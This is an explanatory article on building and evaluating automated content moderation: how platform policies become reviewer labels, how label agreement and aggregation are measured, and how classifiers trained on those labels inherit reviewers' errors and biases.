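# Training automated content moderation on expert human decisions and measuring it against policy goals

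## From a written rule to millions of decisions

Content moderation is deciding which posts stay up on an online platform, which come down, and who may go on posting. Platforms do most of this under rules they write themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of the decisions that platforms took in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, and the rest concerned content reported as illegal.

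Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moderates hundreds of millions of posts a month, according to *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions. This is far more than people can read, so platforms ask trained reviewers to apply the rules to some of the posts, and use the reviewers' judgements to build models that deal with the rest.

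Automated moderation predates the big platforms. Users of Usenet, a discussion network older than the web, were trying out automatic spam filters by 1993, as Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach recount in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020). Platforms later screened text for forbidden keywords and compared uploads with databases of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of known images and videos. Hash matching is good at catching copies. In the 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque attack of 2019, Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million of at least 1.5 million attempts to upload versions of the attacker's video. But hash matching cannot assess a newly written sentence, so platforms turned to classifiers, which are models trained on examples that reviewers have labelled to return a category for an item or the probability of one.

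The latest change began around 2023, when OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described how a large language model (LLM), a general model trained on vast amounts of text, could take a written policy as part of its input and label content by it. The platform can then change the standard by editing the policy text. A trained classifier's standard is fixed at training time, as Mazzoni and Failla (2026) explain in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, so a new rule can mean collecting new labels. When OpenAI released a set of models that apply written policies in 2025, it noted that internally it still ran small, fast classifiers to pick out which content the slower model should examine.

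### One post, from goal to appeal

In March 2023 a Facebook user in the United States shared a news article about a bill in South Carolina that would have made people who have abortions eligible for the death penalty. The caption asked whether the lawmakers' position was that "it's wrong to kill so we are going to kill you". Meta removed the post as a death threat. The Oversight Board reviewed this case and two similar ones, and because it sent Meta written questions, its ruling explains in unusual detail how the aim of a rule is turned into a decision on a post.

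The top level is the policy goal, which is what the rule is supposed to achieve. Meta's stated aim for its Violence and Incitement policy is to prevent offline harm, though the company acknowledges that people often talk of violence without meaning it. Nobody can tell from a post whether harm will follow, so the public rule relies on something a reader can check. It prohibits "threats that could lead to death", and Meta counts statements of intent to commit violence, statements advocating it, and "aspirational or conditional" statements as threats. The South Carolina caption is worded as a statement of intent, but it doesn't express anyone's actual intent.

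The written policy that reviewers apply is usually a longer, internal version of the public rules. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes policies for frontline teams as black-and-white codes, meant to leave as little as possible to personal judgement, because thousands of reviewers have to reach the same answer and platforms train models to predict that answer. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had held senior safety posts at OpenAI and Meta, published sample rules in this style in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024). Their hate speech policy begins with a list of protected characteristics, including caste and serious disease, and a list of unprotected ones, such as profession, hobby and political party. Under this policy, planning violence against people for their religion is hate speech of the most severe kind, but planning it against people for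 their profession is not hate speech, so another rule has to cover it. Such distinctions are a sensible way to get consistent answers, but they can take a code far from the basic concern about people getting hurt.

These policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four platforms' policies, separating category descriptions, the reasons for the rules, and details of how to apply them.

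| Platform | Total words | Details | Rationale | Category descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Meta's text would take well over an hour and a half to read at an ordinary pace, and about four fifths of it is detail. The Bluesky figure is partly a reconstruction. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues drafted the details mainly from the documentation of Hive, whose image classifier Bluesky uses. Long policies can still have gaps. Meta, for example, told the Oversight Board that it gave reviewers no specific guidance on abortion-related content under the Violence and Incitement policy.

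A human reviewer then found that the South Carolina post was a death threat. The user appealed, and a second reviewer found no violation. Meta generally requires two reviews to overturn a removal, so the post went to a third reviewer, who also found a threat. Across the three abortion cases, six of seven reviewers made the same mistake, on posts that the Board considered unambiguous. All seven worked in Asia, and the Board thought they might have missed the American political context, but it could not establish this. Meta does not require reviewers at this level to record their reasons. It analyzed the errors itself and attributed every one to individual reviewers, who had the correct protocols. The three cases reached the Board because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Still, six of seven reviewers making the same mistake looks more like a shared misreading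 than separate errors.

Each decision leaves only a label, which records whether an item violates a policy but not the reviewer's reasoning. A reviewer who thinks the words "kill you" are enough to violate the policy and a reviewer who misses the sarcasm leave the same label. The label also depends on the policy in force that day. *Case as Judge* (2026) includes a test collection of 50,000 posts in which a policy change altered the correct label for 10,000, though the posts stayed the same.

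Large numbers of labels become training data for a classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never receives the written policy. It learns what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from those labelled safe. If reviewers regularly remove political satire containing the word "kill", a model trained on their decisions will score such satire as likely to be unsafe. The Oversight Board has warned that models trained on present-day moderation decisions would repeat the mistakes and biases in them.

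A hostile-speech classifier that predated the South Carolina post had picked it out before any reviewer saw it. The chain forms a loop, in which reviewers judge what a model sends them and their judgements can be used to train the next model.

A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the minimum score at which the system acts. Bluesky's thresholds are public, and Majumdar and colleagues list some of them. An image gets the self-harm label if Hive's classifier scores it 0.96 or higher for self-harm, and the porn label if it scores 0.90 or higher for sexual activity. Larger platforms often use score bands, with automatic action in the top band and human review below it. Meta told the Board that its classifiers were not highly confident about the three abortion posts, which is why human reviewers saw them. Removal is the same whatever a post's score, so the outcome did not reflect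 the classifiers' uncertainty.

Appeals are the last chance to correct mistakes from the earlier steps. In the first quarter of 2023, Meta removed or put behind a warning screen 12.4 million Facebook posts and 7.7 million Instagram posts under its Violence and Incitement policy. It later restored about 315,000 and 96,000 of them, or 2.5% and 1.2%. Those percentages are not error rates, because many people never appeal and some who do get the wrong answer again, like the South Carolina user, whose post Meta restored only after the Board had selected the case. Decisions that people contest are often reversed. The European Commission counts 165 million decisions appealed to platforms in the EU under the Digital Services Act, of which 30% were reversed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the independent body received 43,000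 disputes from users in the year to September 2026 and overturned about three quarters of the platforms' decisions where it could review the content. People contest the decisions that look wrong to them, so neither reversal rate applies to moderation as a whole.

### Three meanings of a correct decision

Whether Meta's system got the South Carolina post right depends on the standard. Judged by moderators' decisions, removal was correct, because two of three reviewers chose it, and a model trained to agree with reviewers would be scored as correct for removing the post. Under the written policy, removal was wrong, as the Board found and Meta conceded. It was also wrong given the policy's goal, because the post threatened nobody and was part of a political argument that Meta says it wants to leave alone.

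In that case the written policy and its goal supported the same decision, but the two can differ. Meta has a "spirit of the policy" allowance for when a strict reading of a rule conflicts with the reason for having it. In *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's use of the allowance to leave up a post that broke the rule on a strict reading. Meta has also used the allowance to take down a video of a beautician and a 14-year-old girl about to be married. The company reasoned that its Human Exploitation policy did not specifically prohibit support for child marriage, but that the policy's purpose covered it. The Board, however, thought the video plainly broke the existing rule against facilitating forced marriage. So a company and the body that reviews its decisions can disagree even about what the written policy says.

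Frontline reviewers do not have the discretion to weigh a rule against its purpose. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that the staff who do have it see only a tiny fraction of cases, while frontline reviewers and models decide nearly all the rest. Most training labels come from people whose job is to apply the text, so a model can reproduce their decisions faithfully and repeat their mistakes wherever the text fails to serve the rule's purpose.

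Each standard also needs different evidence. Agreement with moderators is easy to measure because the labels already exist. Testing fidelity to the written policy requires a reference set, a small collection of items that policy experts (the people who write the policy or have authority to interpret it) have labelled and adjudicated. Success against the policy goal can be seen only in what happens on the platform. One measure is prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content, though it still depends on the written policy's definition of a violation. A system can also meet all three standards at launch and then move further from them over time, which is known as drift.

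### Why rare violations make for many false alarms

A few measures describe how well a system matches the right answers, whichever standard defines them. Suppose a platform runs a classifier over 100,000 posts, of which 1% violate the policy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted posts | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

Recall is the share of violating posts that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that actually violate the policy, here only 900 of 1,890, or about 48%, so if the platform removed every flagged post, more than half of the removals would be mistakes.

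The cause is rarity. One percent of a very large group of permitted posts outnumbers 90% of a small group of violating ones. In general:

precision = (recall × violating share) ÷ (recall × violating share + false positive rate × permitted share)

The same classifier's precision rises to 99% if half the posts in the collection violate the policy, and falls to 8% if one in a thousand does. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when violations are rare. The classifier in the table is 98.9% accurate, while a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

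In 2026, Majumdar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.5 on two collections of 1,000 Bluesky posts each, giving it the platform's policy and treating their own annotations as the right answers. In a random sample, where 2.7% of posts violated the policy, its precision was 0.55. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where 83.7% violated it, precision was 0.88. Judging from the published figures, however, the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of the permitted posts in the second collection, roughly two thirds compared with about 1.5% in the random sample. The permitted posts that Bluesky had labelled were presumably much harder to tell from violations. Precision was higher there only because so few of the posts were permitted, so a precision score means little without the share of violating items in the test.

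F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The classifier in the table has an F1 of 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a system needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. On the random Bluesky posts, the platform's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly nine in ten violations, so its F1 was 0.22. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on the same posts.

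Raising the threshold removes fewer permitted posts but misses more violating ones, and lowering it does the reverse. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a platform may care more about one than the other. Meta told the Oversight Board that it accepted some over-removal under its violence policy because of the risk real threats pose to people's safety. The Board wanted fewer false positives without more false negatives. This requires a model that separates threats from satire better than the old one did, because changing the threshold alone cannot achieve it.

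## How expert reviewers produce the labels

A platform that wants a model to separate threats from satire first needs people to label examples of both, and the people who do this best are scarce. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) rank Pinterest's sources of labels by how far the platform can trust them. Policy experts rank highest, followed by specialists, whose long training qualifies them to label the reference set, and then lead reviewers, who oversee the quality of the large review teams. Those teams rank lowest, along with the models that now share their work. Lower-ranked sources provide more labels for the same money, but each label is less certain to be correct.

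Some of the difference between the levels comes from how much time reviewers have. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, by Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, describes about 150 expert raters and 400 generalists who reviewed videos at Google in 2022. The experts had a long record of better decisions, but they also had no fixed productivity targets, so they could watch more of each video. Generalists had limited time and a playbook of hundreds of fine-grained policies. They often had to guess which parts of a video to watch, so they could easily miss a brief violation. The lack of a violation label is therefore weak evidence that a video contains no violation.

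*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how long expert labels take at Meta. Policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples, which set the standard. Policy teams then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who go on to produce a few hundred labels a week. Those labels often need several rounds of feedback and correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold. These are round numbers, and Liu and colleagues give them while arguing for a training method that needs few labels. But if the timetable is roughly right, a rule that changes every few months will never have a full set of expert labels.

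Each useful label is even more expensive because violations are rare. Facebook's *Modeling contextual uncertainty in crowdsourcing using Gaussian processes* reports that they often make up less than 0.1% of content on the platform, so a thousand posts drawn at random would contain about one. Facebook therefore uses a classifier to choose likely violations for labelling, which saves money but makes the labels depend on what an earlier model could detect. People also label less well when almost everything they see is harmless. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters of Google search ads struggled to stay focused and consistent through a long run of inoffensive examples.

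Platforms are handing some of the labelling to LLMs because of costs like these. When Pinterest replaced the majority vote of three reviewers with LLM labels for measuring prevalence, it cut the cost more than thirtyfold and the turnaround time tenfold. It still pays specialists to label the reference set, because it needs a trusted standard to check the cheaper labels against.

### Agreement beyond chance

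The usual first check on a set of labels is to have two people label the same posts and see how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree on almost everything. If two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 100 posts, they will agree on 80 posts even if they have no flagged post in common.

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B does not flag | Total |
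|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Reviewer A does not flag | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 94 posts. But if each had flagged 10% of the posts at random, both would have flagged the same post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have passed it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

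kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. 0.67 is a fairer description than 94% because, as the table shows, the reviewers agreed on only 7 of the 13 posts that at least one of them flagged. The gap between kappa and percentage agreement widens when violations are rarer. Two reviewers who each flag 1% of posts and agree on 99% of all posts have a kappa of just 0.49.

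Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* (updated in 2024) says that two reviewers looking at the same post should in theory always make the same decision, but that judgements can vary where policies are "not sufficiently prescriptive". Pinterest responds to a low kappa by reviewing both the policy's wording and the reviewers' training, since either could be at fault. A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct, because reviewers who all misunderstand a rule in the same way will still agree with each other. The six reviewers who took the abortion posts for death threats, for example, would have scored well on consistency.

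### Turning several labels into one

When reviewers disagree, the platform still has to choose a label. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, because the vote is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same post.

Majority voting improves accuracy less if reviewers tend to get the same posts wrong. On Pinterest's adult-content reference set, the majority of three reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer, with precision 2.5 points higher and recall 4.0 points higher. The accuracy gain in the example was 7.2 points. Pinterest did not publish the single reviewer's accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but its modest gain is consistent with reviewers making mistakes on the same posts. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that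 most reviewers make, as happened when three reviewers judged the South Carolina post.

The alternative is adjudication, in which someone with more authority decides the disputed cases. This is expensive, so platforms try to use it only where it is likely to change a label. Kumar and colleagues describe a pipeline at Google that first settles conflicting labels by majority vote. It also periodically tests raters on examples with clear answers and keeps labels only from those who score well. These tests catch careless raters but cannot show who has good judgement on hard cases. A specialist team then reviews the labels most likely to be wrong, such as those on ads that raters labelled offensive but an early model scored as harmless with high confidence.

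Adjudication also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed ranking of reviewers. Google fine-tuned a Gemini model to rate ads and compared it with specialists on difficult, borderline examples. When they disagreed, a panel of policy experts decided, and its consensus matched the model's original judgement more often than the specialists'. Kumar and colleagues give no counts, and the comparison covers only disputed ads. Still, it suggests that a platform should test its specialists as well as its generalists, at least on the kinds of cases it most relies on specialists to decide.

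A third approach keeps everyone's vote but gives more weight to reliable people. The difficulty is working out who is reliable when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for medical records, where several observers may record different things about a patient whose true condition is unknown. Applied to moderation, their method runs in a loop:

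1. Take a provisional answer for each post, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as true, and estimate how common violations are and how often each reviewer catches a violation or wrongly flags a permitted post.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each post violates the policy.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step starts with the odds that any given post violates the policy. For each reviewer, it multiplies those odds by the chance that the reviewer would give this answer on a violating post, divided by the chance that they would give the same answer on a permitted one.

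Suppose 10% of posts violate the policy. Ana catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of permitted posts, while Ben and Carl each catch 60% and wrongly flag 20%. If only Ana flags a post, the odds that it violates the policy are (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.02) × (0.4 ÷ 0.8) × (0.4 ÷ 0.8) = 1.25, or a probability of 56%, even though two of the three reviewers did not flag it. If Ben and Carl flag a post and Ana does not, the probability is only 9%.

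Facebook put into production a system that estimates each reviewer's error pattern and each item's true label (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*). The system can also count a classifier's score as another reviewer's vote. It requests another review only when its confidence in the label is too low, which reduced the number of reviews by up to 20% compared with majority voting.

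The basic method assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true answer, but Nguyen and colleagues found that mistakes often depend on the item's difficulty. This matters most when many reviewers misread an item in the same way. If most of them take sarcasm for a threat, the method will treat their answer as correct and rate the few who recognized the sarcasm as less accurate. Only labels from outside the group, such as a policy expert's, can reveal the error.

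### What question the label answers

All these methods assume that the reviewers were trying to answer the same question. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the people who built many labelled text datasets never settled what the question was. The paper distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling asks people for their own view and treats the spread of answers as information, as a survey does, so disagreement may be what the researcher wants to capture. Prescriptive labelling asks people to apply a single view set out in guidelines, whatever they think of it, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work.

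To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
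| The question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The bottom row is the most useful one for a platform. A brief definition did not improve agreement, and the people asked to apply it disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their personal opinions. They apparently filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. Detailed guidelines did improve agreement, which is a good argument for the very long internal policies that platforms write. However, the experiment was small, and it measured only consistency, not whether the guidelines led people to the right answers.

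Moderation seems well suited to prescriptive labelling, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends it for that purpose. A prescriptive question can take different forms. A platform could ask reviewers whether a post breaks the rule against threats, or it could ask whether the post contains a statement of intent to kill someone and use software to apply the rule to their answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two approaches give the same result, as they logically should.

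The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A comment broke the forum guidelines if it was negative about characteristics such as race or religion, was threatening, or used obscene language. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited 20 crowd workers per item in each condition. One set of workers never saw the code and only said which features were present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker ticked any of them. A separate set read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

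People found fewer violations when asked about the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference between the two groups' answers was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals, 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about, and 3.5% of comments overall.

The difference persisted in a further condition, in which workers judged the features but were also told the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This tested whether the people who saw the rule judged differently simply because they knew more about the situation, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a night out. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt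 when their answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly finding that a dog breaks the building's rules could hurt its owner, which makes it a more serious mistake than wrongly describing the dog as large.

The difference in labels also affected the models trained on them. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of violation. In all four settings, the models trained on factual answers were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. With the forum comments, switching to direct judgements improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and moving to a larger model improved it by 2.1%, although results for comments varied a good deal between training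 runs. The models, ResNet-50, ALBERT and BERT, are old and small by today's standards, but the differences in the human labels do not depend on them.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a platform, because the participants were crowd workers applying three-line rules they had just read, and the gap was among the smallest for comments, the setting closest to moderation. Balagopalan and colleagues score models against direct judgements, so a lenient judgement counts as correct. A policy expert might reply that the rule prohibits obscene language and the comment contains some, so the lenient reviewer is wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to judge first and give reasons afterwards.

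This choice matters for platforms because their internal policies reduce a judgement to features that a reviewer can check. By Balagopalan and colleagues' definition, even the prescriptive labelling that Röttger and colleagues describe has reviewers answer a question about facts. Such checklists make labels more consistent, but they may also make them harsher than the labels the same reviewers would give if asked outright whether the post should count as a violation. A platform can test this cheaply by giving each question to a separate group of its own reviewers, using the same few hundred posts. At the least, it should record the exact wording of the question that produced each label.

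### When the disagreement is about values

Reviewers would still disagree on some cases if they paid perfect attention and the questions were perfectly worded, because people differ about what is acceptable. Expertise does not remove this disagreement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that in one misinformation task, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses they checked. Gordon and colleagues object to settling such disagreements by majority vote because it discards the minority's answer as an error. If the people a slur targets recognise it but most other labellers do not, the training data will record the slur as harmless.

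Gordon and colleagues' alternative keeps each labeller's answers separate. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280 who had given details such as their race, gender and politics. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual would rate a new comment. The system's operator then specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men with a certain mix of backgrounds. The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and returns the median jury's result.

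On a scale from 0 to 4, these predictions differed from an individual's rating by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer. The standard classifier's error was larger for Black raters (1.12) than for white raters (0.87), while the new model's errors were 0.65 for Black raters and 0.60 for white raters. A version given only raters' groups, not their individual identities, had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from accounting for differences between individuals. This suggests that one member of a group can't be assumed to represent the rest.

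Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, and the juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. The choice of labellers therefore affects a substantial number of decisions. This does not show that the new decisions were better, because measuring that requires first deciding whose view should count.

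A platform that enforces one policy should give two users who post the same sentence the same result, whichever reviewers are on duty. Röttger and colleagues argue that companies moderate under specific and extensive policies, so they need labels that follow those policies. The raters in the jury study had no such policy and gave their own opinions of what was toxic. Detailed guidelines would presumably have removed some of their disagreement, as they did in the hate speech experiment.

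I think the reply is right about enforcement, but it answers less of the objection than it appears to.

A jury also returns a single verdict, so the dispute is over who shapes it. Under a written policy, the people who draft the text have already made that choice, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the policy can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in drafting it. No policy covers every case, and reviewers use their own judgement on the rest. A majority vote on those cases again favours the most common outlook among the reviewers.

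The two aims also call for different ways of dividing a labelling budget. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated thousands of ways to split a budget between more items and more raters per item, using data that included the same toxicity ratings. Labelling more items was generally better for testing whether a model matches the majority's answer. Only adding raters per item helped capture the range of opinion, and this often took more than ten raters, whereas one to five is usual. A platform with three labels per post can therefore estimate the majority's answer reasonably well across a large collection, but it will know little about how divided people are over any particular post.

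## Training a model on reviewers' decisions

Once a platform has settled on one label for each post, it can train a classifier to predict the labels of posts that nobody has reviewed. In supervised training, the model reads a labelled post and gives a probability that it violates the policy. A loss function then turns any gap between that score and the reviewers' label into a penalty:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the recorded label)

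If reviewers labelled the post as violating, the loss, called cross-entropy, is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over all the examples.

Because of how the loss is calculated, the classifier's score estimates how likely reviewers are to label a post as violating. Suppose the model cannot tell 100 similar posts apart, and reviewers labelled 70 of them as violating. The average loss is lowest when the model gives each post a score of 0.7. The score is a good estimate of whether a post breaks the written policy only if reviewers usually interpret the policy correctly.

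### Finding enough violations

Violations are rare, which makes useful labels expensive and also makes this kind of training difficult. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier from a small GPT model. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The loss is of little help on such data. A model that ignored the text and gave every prompt a self-harm score of 0.0004 would have an average loss below 0.004, leaving almost nothing for training to reduce.

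OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large random batch of real traffic, and the team drew items from it for labeling. They chose some at random, to keep part of the training data representative, and others because their high scores made them likely violations. The rest had scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain and would presumably learn the most from a label.

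To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the model scored 500,000 items and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the items selected through active learning were undesired in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of random items. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. After three rounds, the model trained on the selected items had improved more in every category than a model trained on random ones.

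Like Facebook's classifier-based sampling, the method misses violations that the current model cannot detect. These enter the training data only through the random draw, and if a category makes up 0.03% of traffic, 2,000 random items will usually contain one example or none. Training on the enriched data also tends to inflate the model's scores, since violations are far more common there than in ordinary traffic. A platform therefore has to choose its thresholds using ordinary traffic.

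A model can also learn false associations from skewed training data. OpenAI's training data had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", of which 17 were hateful, and the model learned to score the phrase on its own as hateful. An earlier version did the same with "black women". To correct this, the team added 69,000 artificial sentences built from templates, in which an insult was labelled hateful if it described a group of people and harmless if it described something like a blanket. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The measure summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the model remained biased and could still give a higher hate score to text containing the word "gay".

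### Which mistakes the model copies

Training can average out scattered labelling mistakes. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) corrupted the labels of handwritten digits and found that neural networks still learned the right answers as long as the correct label remained at least slightly more common than any other. Likewise, if 30 of the labels on the hundred similar posts above are wrong, the model's score is still on the correct side of 0.5.

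Training cannot correct a mistake that most reviewers share, and more labels from the same reviewers only make the model more confident in it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that errors in a consistent direction survive standard training, and that a bigger dataset does not reliably remove them. Two review teams with the same overall error rate can therefore produce very different models if one team's errors are scattered and the other's are consistent.

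Dialect is the best-documented example. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. All five classifiers labelled tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. The tweets might have differed in content, so the higher rates alone do not show that the labels were wrong. But an experiment by Sap and colleagues, described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such studies, suggests that the labellers' judgments contributed to the difference. People were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

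Such patterns are hard to find from the labelled data alone, as OpenAI's routine check for mislabelled items shows. The team split the training set in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. If a model's prediction differed from an item's label, the team treated the item as suspect. People checked a sample of the suspect items, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, the team had all the suspect items labelled again. This check can find a label that differs from the labels of similar posts. But a mistake that reviewers make consistently will appear in both halves, so both models will learn it and neither will flag it.

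Newer and larger models also copy labels. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4, a general model, by training it further for moderation. They used about 237,000 items from ten existing collections of human labels, which they had converted to "safe" or "unsafe". The resulting model, SafePhi, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.74 for Meta's Llama Guard. However, the test items came from the same ten collections, so only SafePhi had learned the labelling habits that the test measured.

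Some of those habits are odd. One of the collections sorted tweets about protests by whether they described force or peaceful action, and Machlovi and colleagues counted "force" as unsafe. A tweet reporting tear gas at a Hong Kong protest while the crowd called for peace and harmony was therefore labelled unsafe, and SafePhi classified it as unsafe too. But SafePhi passed a harmless remark about eating yellow snow that people had labelled offensive. A consistent coding rule seems to have influenced the model more than an isolated bad label.

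### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training on the same labels can produce different classifiers. Training software uses a random seed, an arbitrary starting number, to set some of the model's initial weights and to shuffle the examples. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the seed by fine-tuning the same language model 40 times on the same toxic-speech data, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions whose error was close to that of a published model and compared those versions' decisions on four test collections.

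For 34.2% of the posts, at least two of the 35 versions gave different results. This figure tends to rise as versions are added. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of posts, which is a more useful figure for a platform because it normally deploys one model. Together, these figures imply that a typical disputed post split the versions about 30 to 5. With a second model and training set, the figures were 23.9% for any disagreement among 16 versions and 6.9% for a random pair.

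Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it is easy to miss because standard tests report averages. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of posts have the same accuracy, but they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of posts. *ExpGuard* (2026), for example, reports that a newer moderation model's F1 for judging users' prompts in public data stayed between 85.0 and 85.7 over three seeds. That score is stable, but it doesn't measure how many individual decisions changed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measured individual predictions on general language tests and found that they varied significantly with the seed in fine-tuned language models too.

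The models in Gomez and colleagues' experiment probably disagreed more often than they would on a platform. The researchers chose test collections meant to be difficult, with a lot of implicit hate and sentences written to fool classifiers, whereas ordinary traffic consists mostly of posts on which competent classifiers would agree. The published model that set the standard for accuracy was right on 83.4% of posts from the collection it was trained on, but on only 58.1% to 67.8% of posts from the other three. The models disagreed more about posts that had divided human labellers, but they also disagreed about some on which the labellers had been unanimous, so difficulty does not explain all of the disagreement.

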